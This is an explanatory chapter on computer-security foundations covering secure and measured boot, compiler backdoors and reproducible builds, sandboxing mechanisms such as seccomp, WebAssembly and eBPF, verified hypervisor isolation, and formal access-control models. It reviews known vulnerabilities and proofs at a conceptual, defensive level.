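Proofs about a kernel help only on machines that actually run that kernel. The xv6 theorem covers everything from the first boot instruction, but it assumes that the right bytes are in memory at that point. An attacker who can replace those bytes doesn't need to find a fault in xv6. Computers use three related mechanisms against this:

- With *secure boot*, the machine refuses to start software that lacks an accepted signature.
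- With *measured boot*, the machine starts whatever it finds, but records what it started.
- With *remote attestation*, the machine sends a signed copy of this record to another computer, whose owner can then decide whether to trust it.

According to the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), some administrators assume that secure boot must be on because the machine has an encrypted disk or uses attestation, but both work without it.

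### The chain of signatures

Secure boot relies on hashes and digital signatures. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, and with a good one nobody can find two inputs that give the same number. To sign a program, a vendor computes its hash and applies a private key to it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. The machine then starts in stages:

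1. The processor runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This code uses a public key, also fixed in hardware, to check the signature on the firmware, the software stored on the motherboard.
2. The firmware sets up the memory, disks and screen, and checks the boot loader.
3. The boot loader finds the kernel on the disk, checks it and starts it.

Not every PC performs the first step. For the second, PCs follow a standard called UEFI. The firmware keeps an allow list and a deny list of hashes and certificates (a certificate contains a public key and its owner's name), and a program on the deny list doesn't start even if it is also on the allow list. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the hardware maker usually holds the top key, the *platform key*, which determines who may hold a *key exchange key*. Anyone with a key exchange key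 can change both lists. In practice, Microsoft and the hardware maker decide what most PCs will start, unless the owner installs other keys. The NSA says that firmware set to start quickly may skip the check for programs that haven't changed.

### Measurements and attestation

Measured boot stores its record in a protected register, usually in a separate chip called a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM). The register starts at a fixed value, and until the next restart software can change it only by this rule:

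new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The measurement is the hash of the next piece of software. The table uses a toy hash, the last three digits of 31 × old value + measurement. In the last two columns, someone has changed one byte of the boot loader, which changes its measurement from 087 to 530.

| Stage | Measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
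| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 087 | 859 | 530 | 302 |
| Kernel | 655 | 284 | 655 | 017 |

Each stage measures the next one before starting it, so the register already contains the altered boot loader's measurement when that boot loader starts. The boot loader can still report a false measurement of the kernel. With the toy hash, it could report 922 instead of 655 and bring the register back to 284. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find a false measurement that restores the register's value.

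In remote attestation, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The verifier must also know the correct register values for every approved combination of firmware, boot loader and kernel, and these values change with each update.

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes DICE, a different scheme that some chips use. The chip derives each stage's secret from a device secret and the measurements, so modified firmware gets different keys and cannot sign as the original.

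### What an intact chain establishes

Secure boot depends on four premises: the first code and its key are genuine, every stage checks the next one correctly, only authorised people can use the signing keys, and nobody can forge a signature. If all four hold, a key holder signed every piece of software that started, and nobody has altered it since.

Signed software can still have faults. It may even be an old version with well-known faults, because its signature remains valid. The software can also be compromised after it starts. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug an hour after the machine starts, the signatures are still valid and the TPM's registers still hold the expected values.

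### How the premises have failed

Attackers usually need administrator rights or physical access to tamper with the boot process. They still have reason to do so, because malware that starts before the kernel can hide from the kernel and from any virus scanner running on it.

BootHole, published in 2020, was a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader of most Linux systems. GRUB reads its settings from a text file, and a malformed file could make it run an attacker's code. The security company Binarly reported a similar problem, LogoFAIL, in December 2023. Many PCs let their owner replace the manufacturer's logo on the start-up screen, and the firmware code that read these pictures had memory errors. In both cases the signed program was genuine, but no signature covered the data it read.

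Some signed programs undermine secure boot without any malformed input. In January 2025 the security company ESET described a recovery tool, signed by Microsoft, that would start another program from a particular file without checking that program's signature. Microsoft put the tool on the deny list.

PKfail, which Binarly reported in 2024, was a failure of key management. Manufacturers had shipped hundreds of device models with platform keys that were meant only for testing and labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one of these keys had leaked, protected only by a weak password. An attacker who had it could authorise changes to the allow list so that the machine would accept a malicious boot loader as properly signed.

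BlackLotus, malware that appeared in 2022, brings along a signed Windows boot loader from before January 2022, according to the NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide*. A known flaw in this boot loader lets BlackLotus disable the later checks, while the machine still reports that secure boot is active. Remote attestation could have helped, since a verifier that accepted only the current boot loader would have received a measurement that didn't match.

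The most recent cases concern the *root of trust*, the chip or part of a chip that makes the first checks and holds the device's secrets. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to look for security bugs in three open-source projects: Caliptra (used in data-centre chips), OpenTitan (used in Chromebooks) and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably smaller, because 37 of the findings come from repeated searches of the same Caliptra firmware and may include duplicates. In some cases, the bug is a missing precaution that matters only if an attacker can physically tamper with the chip.

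OpenTitan's boot code, for example, stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn a failed check into a successful one.

MacDonald and colleagues also collected 34 known security bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, five of which were publicly disclosed as vulnerabilities between June and August 2026. The firmware is written in Rust, which already prevents most memory errors. Fifteen of the 34 bugs involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or a gap between checking a value and using it. A proof that ruled out these fifteen would need a specification of who may do what. If such a bug is in the chip's permanent code, the manufacturer cannot repair the devices it has already sold.

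### Revocation and rollback

To withdraw a signed program, Microsoft adds its hash to the deny list, but every released version has its own hash and the list has little room. BootHole alone required about 150 hashes, which took up roughly a third of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for the list. According to the NSA, the hashes needed to defend against BlackLotus exceeded the available memory on many devices.

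Linux developers responded to BootHole by giving each boot component a generation number, so that one entry can block everything below a certain generation, which takes less space than listing each blocked version separately. *FAARM* (2025), a design for protecting the firmware of graphics processors, accepts new firmware only if its signature is valid and its version is higher than the last one accepted. A machine that loads the same firmware at every start would have to accept an equal version too, or it would fail to start the second time. The machine must also store the number where an attacker can't reset it.

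Blocking old versions can also lock out legitimate users. The strongest remedy in Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) is to add a 2011 signing certificate to the deny list. This blocks every Windows boot loader signed under that certificate, including those on old installation and recovery disks, so Microsoft leaves companies to apply the measures themselves.

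The 2011 certificates have expired. The dates below come from a November 2026 update to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Hicks, 2025), and the replacements come from Microsoft.

| Certificate | Expired in 2026 | What Microsoft used it to approve | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Changes to the allow and deny lists | KEK CA 2023 |
| UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Other companies' boot loaders, including those for Linux | UEFI CA 2023 |
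| Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

A PC without the new certificates still starts and works normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it can no longer receive Microsoft's security updates for boot components, so its protection against newly discovered boot attacks stops improving. Expiry also doesn't revoke the old certificates, so a PC that still starts its old boot loader will generally start a vulnerable one from the same period too, unless the deny list blocks it.

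### Verified boot code

DICE\*, cited in the paper *TPMSpy* (2026), is a formally verified implementation of the DICE scheme. Its developers proved that the code is functionally correct, memory-safe and resistant to certain timing leaks, and ran it on a small microcontroller. Amazon researchers proved in 2018 that the initial boot code in the company's data centres was memory-safe. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025), Zain, Mähn and colleagues studied the protocol rather than the code, and proved that anyone who could forge an attestation could also forge a digital signature.

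Each of these proofs covers a single link in the boot chain. No published proof appears to cover the whole chain on an ordinary PC, whose firmware is large and comes from several companies. But even a proof that just two file readers were memory-safe would have prevented BootHole and LogoFAIL. Proofs about code could not have prevented PKfail, because the software worked correctly with a key that the manufacturers should never have shipped.

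### Thompson's compiler

A vendor's signature also doesn't show that the program matches its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could plant a back door that appears in no source code at all. He built it in three steps:

1. He wrote a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can carry any other code along with it.
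2. He observed that a compiler written in its own language can pass on knowledge that its source no longer contains. Someone first has to tell the compiler that the symbol `\v` stands for character number 11. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, and each compiler passes the number on to the next.
3. He changed the compiler so that it recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled the compiler itself, it added both changes again.

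Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source. Anyone who used the corrupted compiler to compile the clean source got another corrupted compiler.

For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Cox obtained the original backdoor code from Thompson, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and ran it on a simulated machine. Cox rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean sources and could still log in as administrator with the password "codenih". In the 1970s Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the corrupted compiler. The group noticed something odd only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

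A 2009 worm attacked the compiler for the Delphi language and so spread into programs built with it, according to lecture notes from NYU. Such attacks are rare, and Cox points out that attackers have far easier methods, since almost nobody checks downloaded software against its source.

A proof about source code does not defend against Thompson's attack, but a proof about compiled bytes, like the one for xv6, is a good defence. However, the proof checker is also compiled, so a corrupted compiler could have tampered with it.

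### Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

A build is *reproducible* if the same source code and build environment always produce exactly the same bytes, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains. Outsiders can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the official version, which exposes any code that an attacker added on the vendor's build server. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, for instance because the compiler inserts the date, a user name or a file name.

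In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the Linux distribution Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if others cannot reproduce them, although Gevers later said there would be exceptions. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project runs a server that rebuilds the official packages.

If everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, however, everyone gets the same corrupted result. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test that brings in a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the supplier used A to compile itself, the test goes like this:

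1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. B's bytes will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but if A is honest, both programs behave as s prescribes.
3. Compile s with B, and compare the result with A byte for byte.

If A is clean, it passes, because A and B behave alike and so must produce the same output from s. A compiler with Thompson's back door passes step 1, because it reproduces itself, but fails step 3, because B has no back door to pass on. The difference would have been obvious in Cox's simulation, where the corrupted compiler produced 12,918 bytes from clean source and a clean compiler produced 10,724 bytes from the same source.

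Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. The compiler must give the same output every time, and T must interpret the language of s in the same way. T can be slow, or even malicious in other respects, but it must have no back door that affects this job. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that any tester might choose as T. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not "totally create" themselves, which now seems too pessimistic for compilers.

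The test shows only that a compiler matches its source, which may itself be malicious. In 2024 a developer found a back door in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux. The attacker had hidden it in the published source package, so a faithful rebuild of that package would have included it.

Reproducible builds also make attestation more useful. Reproducible Builds quotes a proposal for servers in Tor, an anonymity network whose users have no reason to trust the server operators. Each operator would publish build instructions for the server's software, and anyone could follow them, compute the expected hash and compare it with the one the server's TPM reports.

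## Sandboxing untrusted programs

Neither signatures nor reproducible builds would have exposed the back door in xz. People also run a lot of code whose author they know nothing about, such as the scripts on web pages. A *sandbox* lets such a program run but confines it to certain resources and actions.

A sandbox confines programs to a set R of resources, such as 64 kilobytes of memory and one open file, if no program can change anything outside R during any run inside the sandbox. Although this claim covers every program, proving it does not require working out what any of them does, because the proof is about the sandbox. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle. The claim covers only changes, so whether a program can learn something about the world outside R is a question of noninterference and needs a separate proof.

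Four mechanisms are common:

| Mechanism | Where the untrusted program runs | What confines it |
|---|---|---|
| Process with filtered system calls | In a process of its own | Page tables, and a kernel that refuses certain requests |
| Software fault isolation, including WebAssembly | Inside another program's process | Checks that a compiler adds to the program |
| Virtual machine | On its own copy of an operating system | A second set of page tables, which that operating system cannot change |
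| eBPF | Inside the Linux kernel | An analysis of the program before it starts |

### Arbitrary code on xv6

Even an ordinary process is a sandbox of sorts. It runs in the processor's user mode, where it can reach only the memory listed in its page table and cannot change that table. To do anything else, such as read a file, it has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The processor then *traps*, which means it leaves user mode and jumps to a fixed address in the kernel. It also traps if the program attempts an illegal operation or a timer goes off.

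*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* proves that no user program can corrupt the xv6 kernel this way. The paper's other theorems about code start from a particular instruction, but this one must hold for any instructions at all. It uses an invariant that is true whenever a core is in user mode:

- The program's registers and memory may contain anything, and its next instruction may be anywhere.
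- The program owns every byte of the pages its page table lets it use. Since ownership is exclusive, none of these bytes can belong to the kernel or to another process.
- Every trap from user mode leads to the kernel's trap handler.

The proof is an induction over processor cycles. It assumes that the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, when the core fetches bytes and tries to execute them as an instruction, and it covers every possible result in the official RISC-V model. Either the core is still in user mode and the invariant still holds, or it has trapped and is at the start of the kernel's handler. Another part of the proof shows that the handler is safe whatever the program left in the registers. The program therefore cannot damage the kernel, however long it runs.

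Kaashoek and Zeldovich's invariant originally required a core running a user program to be awake. While going through every case, they found that a user program can put the core to sleep with the RISC-V instruction WRS.NTO. This is harmless, because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to change the invariant to allow it.

The kernel must also withstand malicious requests. For example, a program file can specify that it be loaded at the top of the address range, where xv6 keeps a page of its own. If the kernel tried to use that address twice, it would deliberately halt. The proof shows that this cannot happen, because xv6 fills the range from the bottom up and reserves real memory for every page, so it runs out of memory and refuses the request long before it reaches the top.

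### What a program under seccomp may still do

A program can delete a user's files without compromising the kernel, because the kernel deletes files on request. Linux therefore has a filter, *seccomp*, that blocks chosen system calls. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a simple version to xv6 that blocks `open`, `link`, `unlink`, `mkdir`, `mknod` and `kill`. A sandboxed program cannot open files, add or remove file names, create directories or device files, or terminate other processes. The same restrictions apply to every process it starts.

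The theorem implies that an unverified program under this filter cannot modify any file, except through files that were already open when it started. But it may still:

- read and write those open files
- request more memory
- start further processes and run other programs from the disk
- read what the user types and print anything on the console.

Because a sandboxed program has access to the console, the theorem does not cover what the screen shows until the next restart. The program can leave behind a process that prints an imitation of the shell's prompt, and users have no way to tell whether the real shell is reading their input. The program can also use up memory, since the theorem allows other programs to fail with an error when none is left.

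On Linux, seccomp gives a weaker assurance. It reduces the number of system calls an attacker can try, but a bug in any call it still allows may let the program escape the sandbox. Nobody has proved a theorem like the one for xv6 about the Linux kernel, which is thousands of times larger.

### Keeping every write inside a region

Switching between processes takes time, which adds up if a browser does it for every call to a small library. *Software fault isolation* keeps the library in the browser's own process and has the compiler add instructions that confine it.

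Suppose the library may write only to the 64 kilobytes from address 5A0000 to 5AFFFF, written in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Before each write, the compiler inserts two instructions. An AND with 00FFFF sets the address's first two digits to zero and keeps the other four, and then an OR with 5A0000 sets the first two to 5A.

| Address the library computed | After AND | After OR |
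|---|---|---|
| 5A1234 | 001234 | 5A1234 |
| 731234 | 001234 | 5A1234 |
| FFFFFF | 00FFFF | 5AFFFF |

A correct address stays the same, and any other becomes an address inside the region. The library may then overwrite its own data and produce wrong results, but it cannot write to the browser's memory.

This argument has some gaps. An eight-byte write that starts at 5AFFFF runs seven bytes past the end, so the memory next to the region must be unusable. The library might also jump directly to the write and skip the two instructions. The usual remedy is to keep the masked address in a register that the library uses for nothing else. That register holds an address inside the region whenever the library jumps, so a write that skips the two instructions still starts inside the region. The compiler must also restrict the targets of jumps, and the library must not be able to overwrite its own code.

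A small checker can check that the compiled code follows the sandbox's rules, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In 2012 researchers published RockSalt, a checker for x86 processors, with a machine-checked proof that any program it accepts stays in its sandbox.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for programs that run in browsers and, increasingly, on servers. Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu (2026) note in *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* that browsers confine WebAssembly code by software fault isolation and use separate processes to protect websites from one another. A WebAssembly program refers to each memory location by its distance from the start of the program's own region. A *runtime* compiles the program for the processor and must keep every access inside that region.

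Mistakes in that compilation can let a program escape the sandbox. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wasmtime* (2026) lists 12 faults that the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, fixed in April 2026. Two of them are critical sandbox escapes found in a search with language models, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). Both involve the compilers that Wasmtime uses.

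In one of these, compiled code on 64-bit Arm processors could calculate the same address in two ways and get different results. Docker's *CVE-2026-34971* explains that the code then checked one address and used the other, so a program could read and write any of the host's memory. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* adds that systems with default settings were safe because a defence against Spectre happened to block the fault.

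Another class of fault is in the code through which the sandboxed program and its host exchange data. When Wasmtime converted text for a program, it relied on a memory address supplied by that program and could write outside the permitted memory. Under the default settings, this usually made the process crash. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* describes a third fault, in which compiled code could read outside the sandbox. Unusable memory around the permitted region helped mitigate this fault. A second barrier of this kind is worth having as long as nobody has proved the first one correct.

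### Compartments that survive a neighbour's compromise

Sandboxing also helps with programs that are faulty but not malicious. A mail program might have one compartment that decodes pictures and another that holds the user's secret key and offers one function, signing messages. If a malicious picture exploits a memory error and takes over the decoder, the key should remain safe.

The C language makes this hard to state. A memory error in C is *undefined behaviour*, after which the C standard no longer restricts what any part of the program does. Schlosser and colleagues therefore use a theorem with a stronger promise. Let P be the compartments to protect and A the rest, which an attacker may control:

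*if A, in machine code, and the compiled P together produce a sequence of events m, then some A′ written in the source language can produce m together with P, or at least the part of m before P itself runs into undefined behaviour.*

The attacker can therefore do only what hostile source code in the decoder's place could do, and such code must respect the interfaces. It can request signatures but cannot read the key directly. Each compartment keeps this protection until an error occurs in its own code.

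Earlier proofs covered only an idealised machine with built-in compartments. The new proof covers an actual mechanism, which attaches a tag to every memory location and checks each instruction against rules about the tags. The main difficulty was that code is now stored in the same memory as data. The old proof replaced the attacker's compartment with a well-behaved one that produces the same events, but a compartment that can read its neighbour's instructions may behave differently after the replacement. Schlosser and colleagues solved this by treating such reads as undefined behaviour. The proof then allows them only in the compartment it is about to replace.

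Memory allocation had a similar problem. A compartment could request memory twice and compare the two addresses to see whether its neighbour had requested any in between. Each compartment now gets its own fixed area of memory.

The result applies to a small C-like language and relies on hardware tags that ordinary processors don't have. It covers only safety properties, so it does not show that compartments can keep secrets from one another. SECOMP, a compiler for a fuller version of C, also has a security proof, but the proof extends only to the idealised level.

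### Verified isolation in a commercial cloud

A *hypervisor* lets several operating systems share one computer, each in a virtual machine that behaves like a separate computer. Cloud companies rely on hypervisors to isolate customers from one another. Two customers' kernels may both use what they number as memory page 5. A second set of page tables maps one kernel's page 5 to, say, real page 1005 and the other's to 2005. Isolation depends on these tables never giving two customers the same real page by mistake.

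Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced a verified component that isolates virtual machines from one another at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. InfoQ (2026) reports that the servers that use it, which run on Amazon's Graviton5 processor, are the first in a major public cloud to have this isolation formally verified. AWS enables the component for every virtual machine it rents out on that processor.

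The engine is written in Rust and sits beneath the ordinary hypervisor, which can change the second set of page tables only through the engine. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine's developers used Isabelle to prove functional correctness and isolation properties. The proofs are more than 330,000 lines long, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*.

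The design keeps the verified part small. The ordinary hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but the engine checks whatever it does to them. A fault in the hypervisor should therefore not expose one customer's memory to another, though it could leave a customer's virtual machine without processor time.

### Programs checked before they enter the kernel

eBPF takes the opposite approach and lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel itself, for instance to filter network traffic or monitor the system. No page table separates these programs from the kernel's data. Linux relies on a *verifier*, an automatic analyser that tracks the possible values of each variable and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. (Despite its name, the verifier is ordinary software without a complete correctness proof.) A compiler then translates the program into machine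 code, and the *runtime*, the kernel code that eBPF programs call, does much of the work.

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. The table shows where the faults were.

| Part of eBPF | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| Compiler | 222 | 8% |
| Tools outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

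(The runtime's share is 71% by another count in the same paper.) Of 642 faults examined more closely, the largest group, 21%, came from mistakes in coordinating simultaneous activities. For example, a lock in one piece of kernel code was safe only if no hardware interrupt ever called that code. eBPF made such calls possible, so the kernel could deadlock. Another 16% were faults in other parts of the kernel that eBPF programs could now reach.

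So even a perfect verifier would have prevented only about a fifth of these faults. The counts don't measure severity, though, and a verifier fault can be especially serious because it may let an attacker's program into the kernel. In one case from 2022, developers added a new type of pointer but forgot to include it in a list of restrictions. The verifier could then treat a variable as 0 when it was really 1, and an attacker could use the difference to read and write kernel memory. The compiler can also introduce faults after the verifier has checked a program. On one type of processor, it added an instruction that overwrote a correct result, so the program that ran differed from the one Linux had checked.

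About 88% of the records come from corrections in the Linux source code, 7% from public vulnerability databases and 5% from syzbot, a service that fuzzes Linux continuously. Some of the faults in the 88% may have been found by fuzzers rather than by programmers reading code, because Chen and colleagues merged a fuzzer's report with a correction when both concerned the same fault, and many corrections don't record how the fault was noticed. Most of these faults never got a public vulnerability number, so a count of published vulnerabilities would leave them out.

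Chen and colleagues also ran syzbot's fuzzer, Syzkaller, for 72 hours on Linux 5.10, a version in which they knew of 514 faults. It ran about 140 million test programs and found three types of crash, all caused by one thread freeing memory that another was still using. The fuzzer reached 47% of the verifier's main file but found no fault there, probably in part because a verifier doesn't crash when it wrongly accepts a program. The inputs also varied little, and of the 4,165 that the fuzzer kept because they reached new code, only 368 contained an eBPF program that passed the verifier. A longer run or a more specialised fuzzer might have done better.

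### What a perfect sandbox still permits

If R includes the user's whole documents folder, a malicious program can encrypt every document and demand a ransom without violating the confinement theorem, even if the sandbox has no faults. On xv6, a user who redirects a sandboxed program's output to an important file puts that file in R, because the file is already open when the program starts. A proof cannot establish whether R is too large, because that depends on what the user wants to protect.

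A sandboxed program can also cause harm through its output. Suppose the program can write only to one folder, but a trusted backup service runs any script it finds there. The program writes a script that deletes the backups, and the service runs it. Such a service is called a *confused deputy* because it uses its own authority on someone else's behalf. The sandbox worked if the definition of confinement covers only the program's own actions, but if it also covers everything that follows from them, R has to include whatever the service can be made to do. In practice, the service should treat the folder's contents as untrusted input.

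Preventing a program from obtaining or leaking secrets is harder than restricting what it can change. Even a program with no files, network access or system calls may use a shared cache to obtain secrets, or to pass them to a cooperating program, without changing anything outside R, unless R has to account for the state of the cache.

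## Access control and the spread of permissions

Someone has to choose which resources a sandbox allows, and on most systems that set keeps changing as people create and share files. *Access control* is the part of a system that records who may do what and checks each request against that record. Even if every check is correct, a series of changes that each follow the rules can give a permission to someone the resource's owner never intended to have it.

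### The access matrix

The standard model of access control is a table called the *access matrix*. It has a row for every *subject* (a user or running program) and a column for every *object* (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's *rights* to the object. In an example from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, Sam owns two files and has shared them with Joe:

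| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Subjects can change the matrix only through a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a short list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Sam shared Data with this one:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file):
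    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

### Can a right spread?

Before giving away a right, a user may want to know whether it can reach people they don't trust. Harrison and colleagues asked whether, given an access matrix and a set of commands, any sequence of commands can enter the right r into a cell that did not already contain it. If not, the matrix is *safe* for r. The user should first take themselves out of the matrix, along with anyone else they trust not to pass the right on, since otherwise the answer will usually be a trivial yes.

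No program can answer this question for every system, because an access matrix can imitate any computer. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, replaces it, moves one cell left or right and changes state. The matrix has one subject for each cell of the tape. Each subject owns the next one, and its "rights" to itself are labels for the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, for the machine's state. If the tape contains 1 0 1 and the machine is in state q with its head over the second cell, the matrix is:

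| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | own | |
| s2 | | 0, q | own |
| s3 | | | 1, end |

Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, on reading 0, write 1, move left and enter state p". The matching command is:

```
command MOVE(s, s'):
    if own in (s, s') and q in (s', s') and 0 in (s', s')
    then delete q from (s', s');  delete 0 from (s', s')
         enter 1 into (s', s');   enter p into (s, s)
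```

Other commands handle moves to the right and create a new subject when the head passes the end of the tape. The label for the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A program that decided safety for every system would therefore solve the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for one fixed set of commands, no program can decide safety for every starting matrix.

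The question remains undecidable even if commands can never delete anything, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. Both can be fixed without changing the main theorem, but they doubt that the paper's definition of safety is the one people need. In Sam's system, for instance, Joe can create a file and give himself *read* access to it, which makes the matrix "unsafe" for *read* although nothing has happened to Sam's files. Sam could ask about Data alone, but that question is also undecidable.

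### Systems where the answer is computable

Harrison and colleagues found two restrictions that make safety decidable. One is to limit each command to a single operation, so a command cannot even create a file and make its creator the owner. The other is to ban commands that create anything. The number of possible matrices is then finite, but deciding safety is still as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems this hard.

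A better approach is to choose commands that make safety easy to decide. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a 1976 system in which a program can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. In this system, now known as *take-grant*, a subject with the *take* right to another can copy any right the other holds, and a subject with the *grant* right to another can give it any right the subject itself holds.

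If all subjects cooperate, rights can travel in both directions along any such connection. Suppose Ann has the take right to Ben, and Ben, who has no rights to Ann, wants a right that she holds:

1. Ben creates a new object, with take and grant rights to it.
2. Ann takes Ben's grant right to the new object.
3. Ann grants the object the right that Ben wants.
4. Ben takes it from the object.

To find out whether a right can reach Ben, a program therefore only needs to look for a chain of connections between him and someone who holds it. (Passive objects, which cannot act by themselves, make the rule longer but not much harder to check.)

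Designers who use the take-grant model cannot invent arbitrary commands, but they can work out in advance where rights may spread. Many capability systems make a similar trade-off. Each subject in a capability system has a capability list, which is its row of the access matrix, while most file systems store the columns by attaching a list of permitted users to each file. A program in a capability system can get a new capability only by creating something or through a connection it already has. seL4 uses a variant of take-grant, and its integrity theorem depends on bounding a program's future authority in this way.

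### Bell and LaPadula's rules

The matrix tracks rights, but not information. Joe can't give anyone else the right to read Data, but he can copy its contents into a file of his own and share that. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation devised rules against such copying for military computers. They gave every user a clearance and every file a classification, from unclassified to top secret, and added two main rules to the matrix:

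- **The simple security property.** Nobody may read a file classified above their clearance.
- **The \*-property** (pronounced "star property"). An untrusted program may not write to a file classified below the level at which it is currently working.

The second rule defends against *Trojan horses*, programs that secretly misuse the access of whoever runs them. A state is *secure* if every current access obeys the rules. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, points out that the model tacitly assumes the machine limits users to the accesses the state records.

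Under Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, if a system starts in a secure state and no step introduces or keeps a forbidden access, every later state is secure. Supporters of the Bell-LaPadula model cited this theorem as a reason to trust the model. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean replaced the \*-property with roughly its reverse, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the altered model. The proof is just an induction over steps, and it works for almost any definition of "secure state", good or bad.

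*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes "System Z", which has only one type of action. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, the system lowers every user and file to the lowest level and grants the request. Every state obeys Bell and LaPadula's rules because nothing is classified any more, yet everyone can read everything.

Some defenders replied that the model implicitly includes a *tranquility principle*, which forbids changing the level of a file in use. McLean answered that the 1976 statement of the model didn't mention this principle and included an example rule that broke it. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, pointed out that a 1973 volume had included the principle. His main defence was that the model had never claimed to cover every aspect of security, and that designers could add a requirement if they wanted to exclude System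 Z. He also gave a legitimate use for a rule like System Z's, in which a soldier about to be captured may need a portable computer to overwrite all its files and then mark them unclassified.

Bell is right that a definition isn't wrong merely because it leaves something out, but McLean's objection still applies to how people used the model. He cites the US government's 1983 evaluation criteria, which described the \*-property as sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z is a counterexample to that claim. Noninterference excludes System Z because it restricts what low users can observe rather than which accesses are open at one moment.

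### Asking a solver about a cloud policy

Companies that rent cloud storage control access to it with written policies. In Amazon's AWS, each rule in a policy allows or denies certain *principals* (users, programs or accounts) certain actions on certain resources. In the simplest case, AWS permits a request if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logic. One of their examples is a policy for a university course:

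1. Allow everyone to read every file in the folder cs240.
2. Deny students access to cs240/Answer.pdf.

The author presumably wanted teaching assistants to see the exam answers and students not to. With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the policy permits exactly the requests that satisfy this formula:

a = read ∧ r starts with "cs240/" ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ a = read ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

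To find out whether outsiders can read anything, we add the condition p ≠ student ∧ p ≠ assistant and give the result to an *SMT solver*, which extends a SAT solver with rules for text and numbers. One solution is:

p = stranger, a = read, r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

The deny rule stops only students, so anyone else can read the answers, including a student who signs in with an account the university doesn't know about. The fix is to replace both rules with ones that let students read the exam and let assistants read both the exam and the answers. The formula for outsiders then has no solution, which proves that the new policy gives them no access, whatever request they send.

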